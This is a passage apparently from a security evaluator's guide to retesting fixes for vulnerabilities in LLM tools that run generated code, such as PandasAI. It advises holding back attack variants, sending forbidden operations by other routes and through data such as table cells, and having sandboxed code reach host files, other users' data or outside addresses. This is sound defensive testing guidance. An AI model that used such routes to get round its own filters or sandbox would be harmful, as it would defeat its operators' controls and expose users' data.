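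The retest should include variants that the developers haven't seen. An evaluator can send several examples with the report and hold back a few, so that a patch that recognises only the examples sent will fail. For a repaired filter, the variants should reach the forbidden operation by different routes and arrive from different sources, including a table cell. For a sandbox, how the code is written matters much less, so the evaluator should vary what the code tries to reach, such as the host's files, another user's data or an outside address.

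Ordinary questions belong in the retest too. PandasAI should still answer one about osmosis, and a hotel finder should still find L'Aquila.

If a held-back variant works, the evaluator should report it as a failed repair and cite the original CVE, even if the variant later gets a new number. If every variant fails, the instance can be closed for that version. But the design finding should stay open if the product still runs generated code with its own permissions, even if the filter stopped everything the evaluator tried.
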